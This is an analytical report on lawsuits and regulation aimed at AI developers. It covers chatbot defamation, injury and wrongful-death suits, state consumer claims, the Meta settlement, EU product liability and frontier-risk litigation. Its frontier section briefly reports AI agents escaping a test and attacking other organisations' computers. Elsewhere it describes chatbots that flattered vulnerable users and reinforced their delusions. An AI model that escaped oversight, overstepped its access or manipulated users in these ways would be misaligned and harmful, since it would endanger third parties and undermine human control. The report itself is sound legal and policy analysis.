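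German claimants have had more success. Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, which is funded by donations. The Hamburg Regional Court treated the statement as xAI's own and prohibited the company from repeating it. A claimant who asks a German court for such an injunction doesn't have to prove negligence or financial loss, the two points on which Walters failed. Another German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging that ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

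The Hamburg order forced a developer to act, but it concerned one claim about one organisation, and a filter would probably be enough to comply. Correction requests under the GDPR have the same limitation. Ignoring a reported falsehood is risky for a developer, but the thousands that nobody has reported carry much less risk. The cheapest response is therefore to suppress the reported statement and leave the model unchanged. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT presented him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. His lawyers gave the company 28 days to correct the error, and he never sued.

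### Error rates since the complaints

The evidence on error rates doesn't suggest the complaints had a general effect. In its 2024 announcement, noyb quoted a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3 and 27 per cent of the time. Those figures came from a test of chatbots summarising news articles, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong when asked about a person.

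OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, is a closer measure of the problem the complaints raised. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of the questions and o4-mini to 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the older model o1. OpenAI released the two newer models in April 2025, 20 months after Olejnik's complaint and almost a year after noyb's first.

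A clear improvement came later that year. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that models answer without web search, o4-mini was wrong 75 per cent of the time and declined to answer 1 per cent of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26 per cent of the time and declined 52 per cent. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, 22 per cent against 24, so nearly all of the improvement came from guessing less. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures don't show how often its current ones are wrong.

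*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains why language models keep guessing. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so developers who want a high score have a reason to let their models guess.

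The likely causes of improvement in chatbots' accuracy have nothing to do with privacy law. Developers compete for business customers, who won't keep paying for a tool that invents facts, and they have a commercial reason to add web search, which makes a chatbot a stronger rival to Google. Legal pressure may also have contributed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, raised inaccuracy in its 2023 order against OpenAI, and a company with several open complaints has a reason to show progress. But no one has produced a document or sequence of events linking a drop in general error rates to a legal case.

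### Whether accuracy law fits probabilistic output

OpenAI argues in its defence that a language model predicts words and does not look up facts. The company warns users that answers may be wrong, and it told noyb that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". On this view, the GDPR's accuracy rule suits records, but no developer can meet it for generated text. A strict reading could make it illegal for any chatbot to discuss living people, including a prime minister.

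noyb accepts that consequence, at least for systems that can't produce accurate results. In its words, "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." It also rejects the warnings, because a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't meet it. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT took a similar view of warnings in a preliminary report in May 2024, which found them helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

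Both positions go further than the text of the law requires. The GDPR requires every reasonable step, and what is reasonable can change as the technology improves. In 2023 OpenAI could perhaps argue that it had no good way to stop a model from guessing. That argument became much harder to make once one of its own small models declined half the questions in a test. A regulator could now require developers to measure how often their models make false statements about private people, and to train the models to decline to answer when unsure. This would help people who have never heard of noyb, and OpenAI could comply without having to find Holmen's data in the model, which doesn't store information as separate entries.

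The size of the penalty would matter. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the developer, a false one costs it c, and declining is worth nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c at 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c at 9, whenever it is more than 90 per cent sure. For most private people, the legal part of c is close to zero at the moment. ChatGPT's false claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder has so far led only to some correspondence and legal fees for OpenAI. A very high c would cause a different problem, because it would also benefit people with real convictions, including politicians. With c at 99, a chatbot would have to be more than 99 per cent sure before it mentioned anyone's criminal record.

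## What have lawsuits over chatbot injuries changed?

Since October 2024, people harmed after long conversations with chatbots, and the families of some who died, have sued the companies behind them. Character.AI and OpenAI have responded without waiting for a trial. Both have added protections, mostly for teenagers, and Character.AI has stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But there is little independent evidence that the protections work, and most do nothing for adults, who make up a large share of the claimants.

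### What a claimant has to prove

The families rely mainly on product liability, the branch of American law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective goods. A claimant must prove that the chatbot is a product, that its design is defective or it lacks a necessary warning, that this caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Most families also claim negligence, in case strict liability fails.

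Even the first element, showing that software is a product, used to be a serious obstacle because courts tended to see software as a service. In California, a claimant can argue that a product was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, make this argument against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

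A claimant has a stronger case if the company could easily have built something safer. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

Causation is likely to be the hardest element for the families to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, for which nobody else is liable. The families argue that a company can foresee the danger if it designs a product to keep vulnerable people talking. Both sides can use the chat logs, which record everything the chatbot wrote and anything the user revealed about earlier suffering.

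Companies have three further defences. They can argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects a chatbot's answers. They can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence suits a social network better than a chatbot, because the developer's own system writes the chatbot's answers. Finally, they can argue that the user misused the product or broke its terms of use.

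The first two defences used to end most cases against social media companies early. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts now let more of these cases continue to discovery and trial. Claimants have improved their chances by challenging a product's design instead of the content people see on it. In the chatbot cases, they object to human-like mannerisms, a tendency to agree with everything the user says, and a memory that stores intimate details. The distinction between design and content is less clear for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot's flattery consists of words.

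### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology two months earlier.

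Tech Justice Law and a law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented Garcia. The Center for Humane Technology, which says it helped to launch the case, advised on technology and policy. Garcia sued for product liability and negligence. She also claimed that the company had deceived users with chatbots that posed as licensed therapists, and that it had profited unfairly from her son's data.

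On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed all but one of Garcia's claims to go ahead, including those against Google and Character.AI's founders. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, which left Character.AI free to argue the point again. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) overstates the ruling in Garcia's favor by presenting it as a decision that the output falls outside the First Amendment. Dinçer works for Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia. Conway also treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in the conversations.

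Even so, the ruling gave Garcia access to discovery and made a jury trial a real possibility. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and those of several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but don't have to.

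### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine, represented by the law firm Edelson and Tech Justice Law, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the Raines' son Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use and got round its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point could hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because a jury may ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation if it had detected the danger that many times.

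Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought seven more cases against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. They then asked for one judge to handle the legal questions and exchange of documents shared by all eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the people involved. Five of the eight cases concern deaths. Only two of the dead were minors, and the others were 23, 26 and 48.

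In February 2026 a judge granted the request to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered 12 and are known together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. They had reason to, because theirs was the oldest case and the order paused all 12 until a new judge took over. A bank that had brought a separate case against OpenAI also objected. The dispute was awkward for Tech Justice Law, which had requested the coordination that a family it had represented opposed.

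By July the proceeding had grown to about two dozen pending cases, and the claimants' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, and warned them to cooperate without "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is also a defendant. More than a year after the Raines sued, no trial date for their case appears to be public.

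In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more claims, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His father says that a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months convinced his son that he could not live a good life. The other two claimants are adults recovering from psychosis that they say the chatbot caused.

OpenAI also faces injury claims outside the coordinated proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His family sued in state court over the deaths, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal case because of the state one, but he refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

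### Changes to Character.AI and ChatGPT

The companies began to change their products long before the courts had made much progress.

| Date | Lawsuit, hearing or law | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a self-harm warning, stricter models for minors and a notice after an hour's use |
| 9–12 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It describes a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
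| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis handling the same day |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, SB 243 | |
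| 27–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | OpenAI describes an update for users in distress; Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI starts to roll out age prediction |
| 13 February 2026 | Ten days after the order coordinating 12 cases | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of them, from ChatGPT |

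OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress. It also predicts users' ages from their behaviour and gives those it thinks are under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured users sue.

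The timing is strong evidence that the lawsuits had some effect, but they weren't the only cause of the changes. Character.AI must have been working on its first changes before Garcia sued, because a company can't design and test a new model for minors in a day. Her suit more likely affected when the company announced those changes than whether it made them. The December changes came within days of the Texas suit, so they may also have been underway already.

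The ban on open-ended chat for minors is harder to explain as something Character.AI would have done anyway. It removed a main feature for all minors, who by the company's count were less than a tenth of its users. By then the company had lost its motion to dismiss Garcia's case, several other families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about its effects on children. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. Many of those reports were about the lawsuits, so the families deserve much of the credit. The ban was not a term of the settlement, which came later.

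The Raines' suit probably sped up OpenAI's parental controls. On the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans early, and it launched the controls about a month later. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to predict users' ages, because it wanted to allow adults more mature content and needed a way to tell which users were adults. It had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. When it retired the model altogether, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have made that decision easier, but low use could explain it.

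After Reuters published Meta's internal rules for chatbots, the company began training its chatbots in August 2025 not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. No wrongful-death suit had prompted the change. Bad publicity and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes without such a suit, although a bereaved parent's lawsuit is a very effective way to generate both.

### Do the protections work?

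OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, on its own model. In October 2025 it reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version, which means the failure rate fell by about three-fifths. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But it also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people, so even a small failure rate among them would matter a great deal.

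An outside test was less encouraging. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to two of OpenAI's models. It counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from the older GPT-4o. It tested the first release of GPT-5 through the developer interface, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for the later update. But the result suggests that newer models aren't automatically safer, and that findings depend heavily on who designs the test.

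A more basic weakness of parental controls is that teenagers can avoid them. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction should make this harder, because it doesn't depend on what someone enters when they sign up. It can still mistake a teenager for an adult, and a system designed to make this error rare will wrongly restrict many adults.

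None of this evidence measures injuries. Suicide is rare and has many causes, so a fall in the national rate would be weak evidence of how well one company's safeguards work. OpenAI could learn more by tracking what happens later in conversations that begin with signs of distress, but outsiders would need its data to check the result.

Many of the changes concern minors, although three of the five people who died in the first eight cases were adults. Parental controls would not have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23. ChatGPT responded with a farewell when he indicated that he was about to end his life. Adults' safety depends on how the model itself behaves in a crisis, which is harder to improve than settings are and much harder for a court to check.

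### Suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed. The eight coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, but filed separately in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine courts may therefore consider much the same claims.

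The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it knew of serious dangers. The dangers they list include encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions and giving bad medical or tax advice. They cite whistleblowers who said that OpenAI released models after too little testing. They also argue that OpenAI created a false impression of safety through its non-profit status, a pledge of computing power for safety research that it never fulfilled, and app store ratings that listed ChatGPT as suitable from the age of 12 or 13. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

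The states' second main claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without valid consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana relies partly on its state privacy law. A mother and her two children made similar allegations in a proposed federal class action the day before the states sued.

The deception claim has a large advantage over the families' claims because a state has to prove only that OpenAI misled consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Some of the statements are easier to challenge than others. A court may dismiss "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary advertising talk, but an age rating is a specific claim to parents. The pledge about computing power was also specific, but few parents are likely to have heard of it before letting their children use ChatGPT.

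A victory for the states might also leave the product unchanged. If OpenAI's offence is misleading people about the risks, it could in principle comply by describing them honestly. To change the design, the states will need to persuade judges that it is itself unfair or unlawful, or get changes in a settlement. Their argument that the model's flattery and imitation of human emotion are ways to manipulate users and make them dependent comes closer to a complaint about the design.

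OpenAI may answer the claim that it gave millions of parents false assurances with a defence like the one it has used in private cases. A woman sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is reasonable when the case concerns one user's crime, but it would be much less useful against the claim about assurances to parents.

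### What Meta accepted in its settlement with the states

The states have recently used similar claims to change another company's products. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Twenty-nine states joined the data claims, which were based on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

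On 6 August 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $567 million and change how young people use its platforms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Twelve days later, a separate and much larger case, which state attorneys general had filed in October 2023, went to trial in California. Meta settled on 26 August with 52 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

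The terms are specific enough for an outsider to check, whereas those of Garcia's settlement are confidential. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block on overnight use, which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General. Parents also get stronger supervision tools. Meta says the changes will apply automatically in the participating states and territories and that most must stay in place for ten years. A judge signed the agreement as a consent judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the states can go back to court if Meta breaks it.

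Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that the deal costs Meta little and puts pressure on its rivals. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, a little under 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The design terms may cost Meta more if teenagers spend less time on its apps and see fewer advertisements, which would explain why it immediately called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits. Meta's motive is self-interested, but shared limits could be useful, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can otherwise just open TikTok.

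It is too early to know whether the limits will improve teenagers' health. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important decisions about how to implement and evaluate the protections have yet to be made. The institute has made nine recommendations for independent oversight. It wants the overseers to check whether the settlement measurably reduces risks to young people, a stricter test than whether Meta has turned on the required features.

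A time limit would be easy to copy for a chatbot, and it might interrupt the months of increasing dependence that some of the claimants describe. It would not prevent dangerous advice, which can arrive in the first five minutes. If the states' cases against OpenAI took as long as the one against Meta, about 34 months, they would end in August 2029.

### What advocates want courts to order

*Designing Technology Remedies*, by Tech Justice Law, the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a centre at the University of Southern California, examines nearly 100 earlier remedies, including settlements with tobacco and e-cigarette companies. It also draws on consultations with state attorneys general and claimants' lawyers. It concludes that money alone rarely changes an industry, because companies can pay out of continuing profits, and that courts should combine payments with orders about conduct.

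Chapman and colleagues recommend three kinds of orders. The first would require changes to the product, such as banning unsafe features, making the default settings safer for minors, or deleting data the company obtained unlawfully. The second would give users and parents working controls and a way to report harm, with a deadline for the company to respond. The third would change how the company is run by requiring it to appoint a senior compliance officer, accept an outside monitor with the power to audit it, and give independent researchers legal protection.

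They are sceptical of some familiar remedies. Staff training tends to achieve little by itself, and asking users to consent to targeted uses of their data, as Meta has done in Europe for years, may also underperform.

The most interesting proposal is to measure the effects of product changes with a universal-holdout experiment, in which a company keeps a random group of users on an older version of its product while everyone else gets the new features. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the changes. This could settle many of the doubts about whether protections work, and a monitor could verify the results. For crisis features, the experiment raises an ethical problem because some people at risk would go without a safeguard that the company believes will help them. A company could test different versions of a safeguard against each other instead, but it would learn less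 about how much the safeguard helps overall.

Tech Justice Law represents people who are suing OpenAI, so the paper is partly a list of what its clients may ask for. Much of the list is still sensible, but a judge who ordered all of it would be supervising a technology company for years, and few judges have the expertise or desire to do that. An AI developer is therefore more likely to get an outside monitor through a settlement than a court order, and the Meta case suggests that developers will agree to such a settlement mainly when a trial has begun or is close.

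### The revised Product Liability Directive in Europe

European claimants will soon have a stronger version of the same kind of claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so it may not cover a chatbot's older models.

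The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a business. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the claimant did not use for work. As in American strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

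The greater change may be to the rules on evidence. European courts generally have nothing as broad as American discovery, so a bereaved parent might never see a developer's test results. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that type of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

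A company also stays responsible for defects that arise later if it still controls the product, for example through software updates. This rule suits chatbots because developers change them constantly. In most countries, a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about excessive flattery, a fault that OpenAI has publicly acknowledged.

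When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against any importer or authorised representative it has in the EU. An American court is also more likely to enforce a European award of damages than a European fine.

Developers may raise the free speech argument in another form. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice. A reader had injured her foot by leaving grated horseradish on it for hours, as the newspaper recommended. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. Claimants will reply, like the Raines, that the defect is in the system that produced the answer. European courts will have to decide between these arguments, which could take years.

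The directive doesn't let courts order a safer design. A claimant who wants one would have to seek an injunction under another law, perhaps through a representative action. The directive's influence on developers will depend on how many people claim and how much they receive. European courts usually award much less for a death than American juries do, so the disclosure rules could influence developers more than the damages do.

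## Can litigation reach frontier risks before serious harm occurs?

Litigation can reach frontier risks before a catastrophe, but governments are much better placed than private claimants to bring such cases. Someone who fears a dangerous AI system usually can't sue until it has hurt them, whereas a state attorney general can act against a misleading safety claim or a threat to the public. California tried both approaches against OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had attacked other organisations' computers. By then OpenAI had changed some of its practices without a court order.

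### Obstacles for private claimants

American federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury or an imminent risk of one. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but not the other 6,332, because the error had stayed in TransUnion's files. Someone who fears that a future model will help start a pandemic has a weaker claim than those 6,332, because nothing links the danger to that person in particular. State courts set their own rules, but private claimants can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property.

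Causation is hard to prove when several people and products contribute to a disaster. If terrorists made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the victims' families would have to prove that the attack would have failed or killed fewer people without it. The developer would argue that the terrorists could have got the same help from textbooks, the web or rival chatbots. Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In 1980 California's Supreme Court ruled on claims by people harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Nobody could establish which company had made each mother's pills, so the court let them claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to market share. That approach may be harder to apply to chatbots, because the pills were interchangeable, whereas one chatbot may refuse a request that another answers.

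The damages could also exceed what a company can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is more than any AI developer could pay. A company that would go bankrupt after a $1 trillion disaster has no extra financial reason to prevent a $16 trillion one, so the threat of damages is weakest for the most harmful disasters.

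Much of the evidence is inside the company, but a claimant needs enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss before discovery begins. Even a government with subpoena powers can struggle to get them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, a member of the public would get even less.

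Finally, the riskiest system may never reach a customer. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and identifies automated AI research as one of its most consequential uses. Product liability and consumer law are hard to apply to such a model because nobody has bought it or seen it advertised. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Lawfare's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the company's July incident.

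Courts can act early when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to keep him off OpenAI's products and make the company check for new accounts. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May. She could name the person who threatened her, describe what he had already done and propose a simple remedy, but someone worried about a model still in training can rarely do any of these.

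### Liability as a safety tool

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He argued that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a disaster, courts should award punitive damages, even if the developer acted without malice. The award would reflect the larger risk the developer had taken. Weil also wants strict liability for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, and compulsory insurance.

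A simplified version of the calculation is

D = p(H − W) / q

where D is the punitive award in each successful case, p is the probability of a catastrophe, H is its cost, W is the most that the developer and its insurers could pay, and q is the probability that the same hazard first causes a smaller accident and a successful claim.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. The expected uncompensated loss is $49 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model causes a smaller accident and someone successfully sues over it, the court should add about $2.45 billion to the ordinary damages for that accident. The developer would then face the full expected cost of its decision in advance and could choose the cheapest way to reduce it.

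The idea is attractive because a developer usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. An insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. But the size of the award depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the award should be $24.5 billion, but a jury would have little basis for choosing that figure over one based on a different probability.

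American constitutional law is also a problem. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury can't use them to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $2.45 billion would be 245 times that amount. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and even that might not survive a constitutional challenge.

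This approach also relies on a warning accident whose victim wins in court. Some disasters may happen without a warning accident, and a victim may prefer to settle privately. The less likely such a win is, the larger the award has to be to keep the same incentive, which makes it even harder to defend.

Insurance has a related weakness, because insurers normally set prices from past claims and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Governments can respond as the United States did with nuclear power, where reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable for losses above that amount, and Congress decides what to do about them. A similar scheme for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but the public would still bear the largest risks.

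The policy writer Dean Ball objects to relying on courts at all, because judges and juries would set safety standards one case at a time, after the harm, and developers could not know in advance what the law required. He has proposed that governments license private bodies to set standards and protect developers who meet them from tort claims. This would be more predictable, but developers could shop for a lenient body, and victims would lose their claims if its standards were poor. Liability is probably most useful for accidents that are expensive enough to worry a developer but small enough for the developer to pay for.

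### False safety claims

The state can sue a developer over misleading public promises before anyone is hurt. Under California's unfair competition law, the attorney general must prove that a statement was likely to deceive people, but doesn't need to find a victim who relied on it. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total can be large if millions of people saw the statement.

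California is using this law to challenge how OpenAI described its testing. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. This approach can address internal testing because the company described it publicly. But as with the other states' claims about ChatGPT, OpenAI could comply by changing its statements without changing its practices.

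### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity with the stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and charity law restricts what it can do with its assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce that purpose without waiting for an accident, so OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a more conventional company gave them unusual influence.

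Several groups urged them to use it. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the US non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped organise an open letter in spring 2025 asking both attorneys general to keep the charity in control. California non-profits went further in their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, asking for the charitable assets to go to independent organisations.

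In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control and said it had consulted civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That September the attorneys general warned the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to ensure AI was deployed safely, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They allowed a revised restructuring in October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation secured concessions on charitable assets and safety. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns in safety decisions, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

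The attorneys general deserve most of the credit, because only they could credibly threaten to block the plan and their investigation predated the 2025 letter. The campaigners probably helped by making it politically difficult to approve the plan quietly, but they didn't get the transfer of assets. The concessions changed who makes safety decisions, but their effect on how OpenAI tests its models is less clear, and its agents escaped from a test nine months later.

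Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued to stop the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated money. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, partly because she thought it a toss-up whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She offered a trial in spring 2026, but OpenAI completed the restructuring before then. Musk could claim an injury as a donor, which most people worried about OpenAI could not. But his commercial interest made it easy for OpenAI to present the case as an attack by a rival.

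Shareholders have a related claim under company law. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profits against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Such a suit doesn't require an accident, but courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

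### Laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to assess severe risks and report certain incidents. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

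| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models |
| Who can raise a problem | Anyone can report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services; safety staff have whistleblower protection | Anyone can write to the attorney general, with no right to a decision | Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission; an expert panel can alert it; other people can complain to national authorities |
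| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

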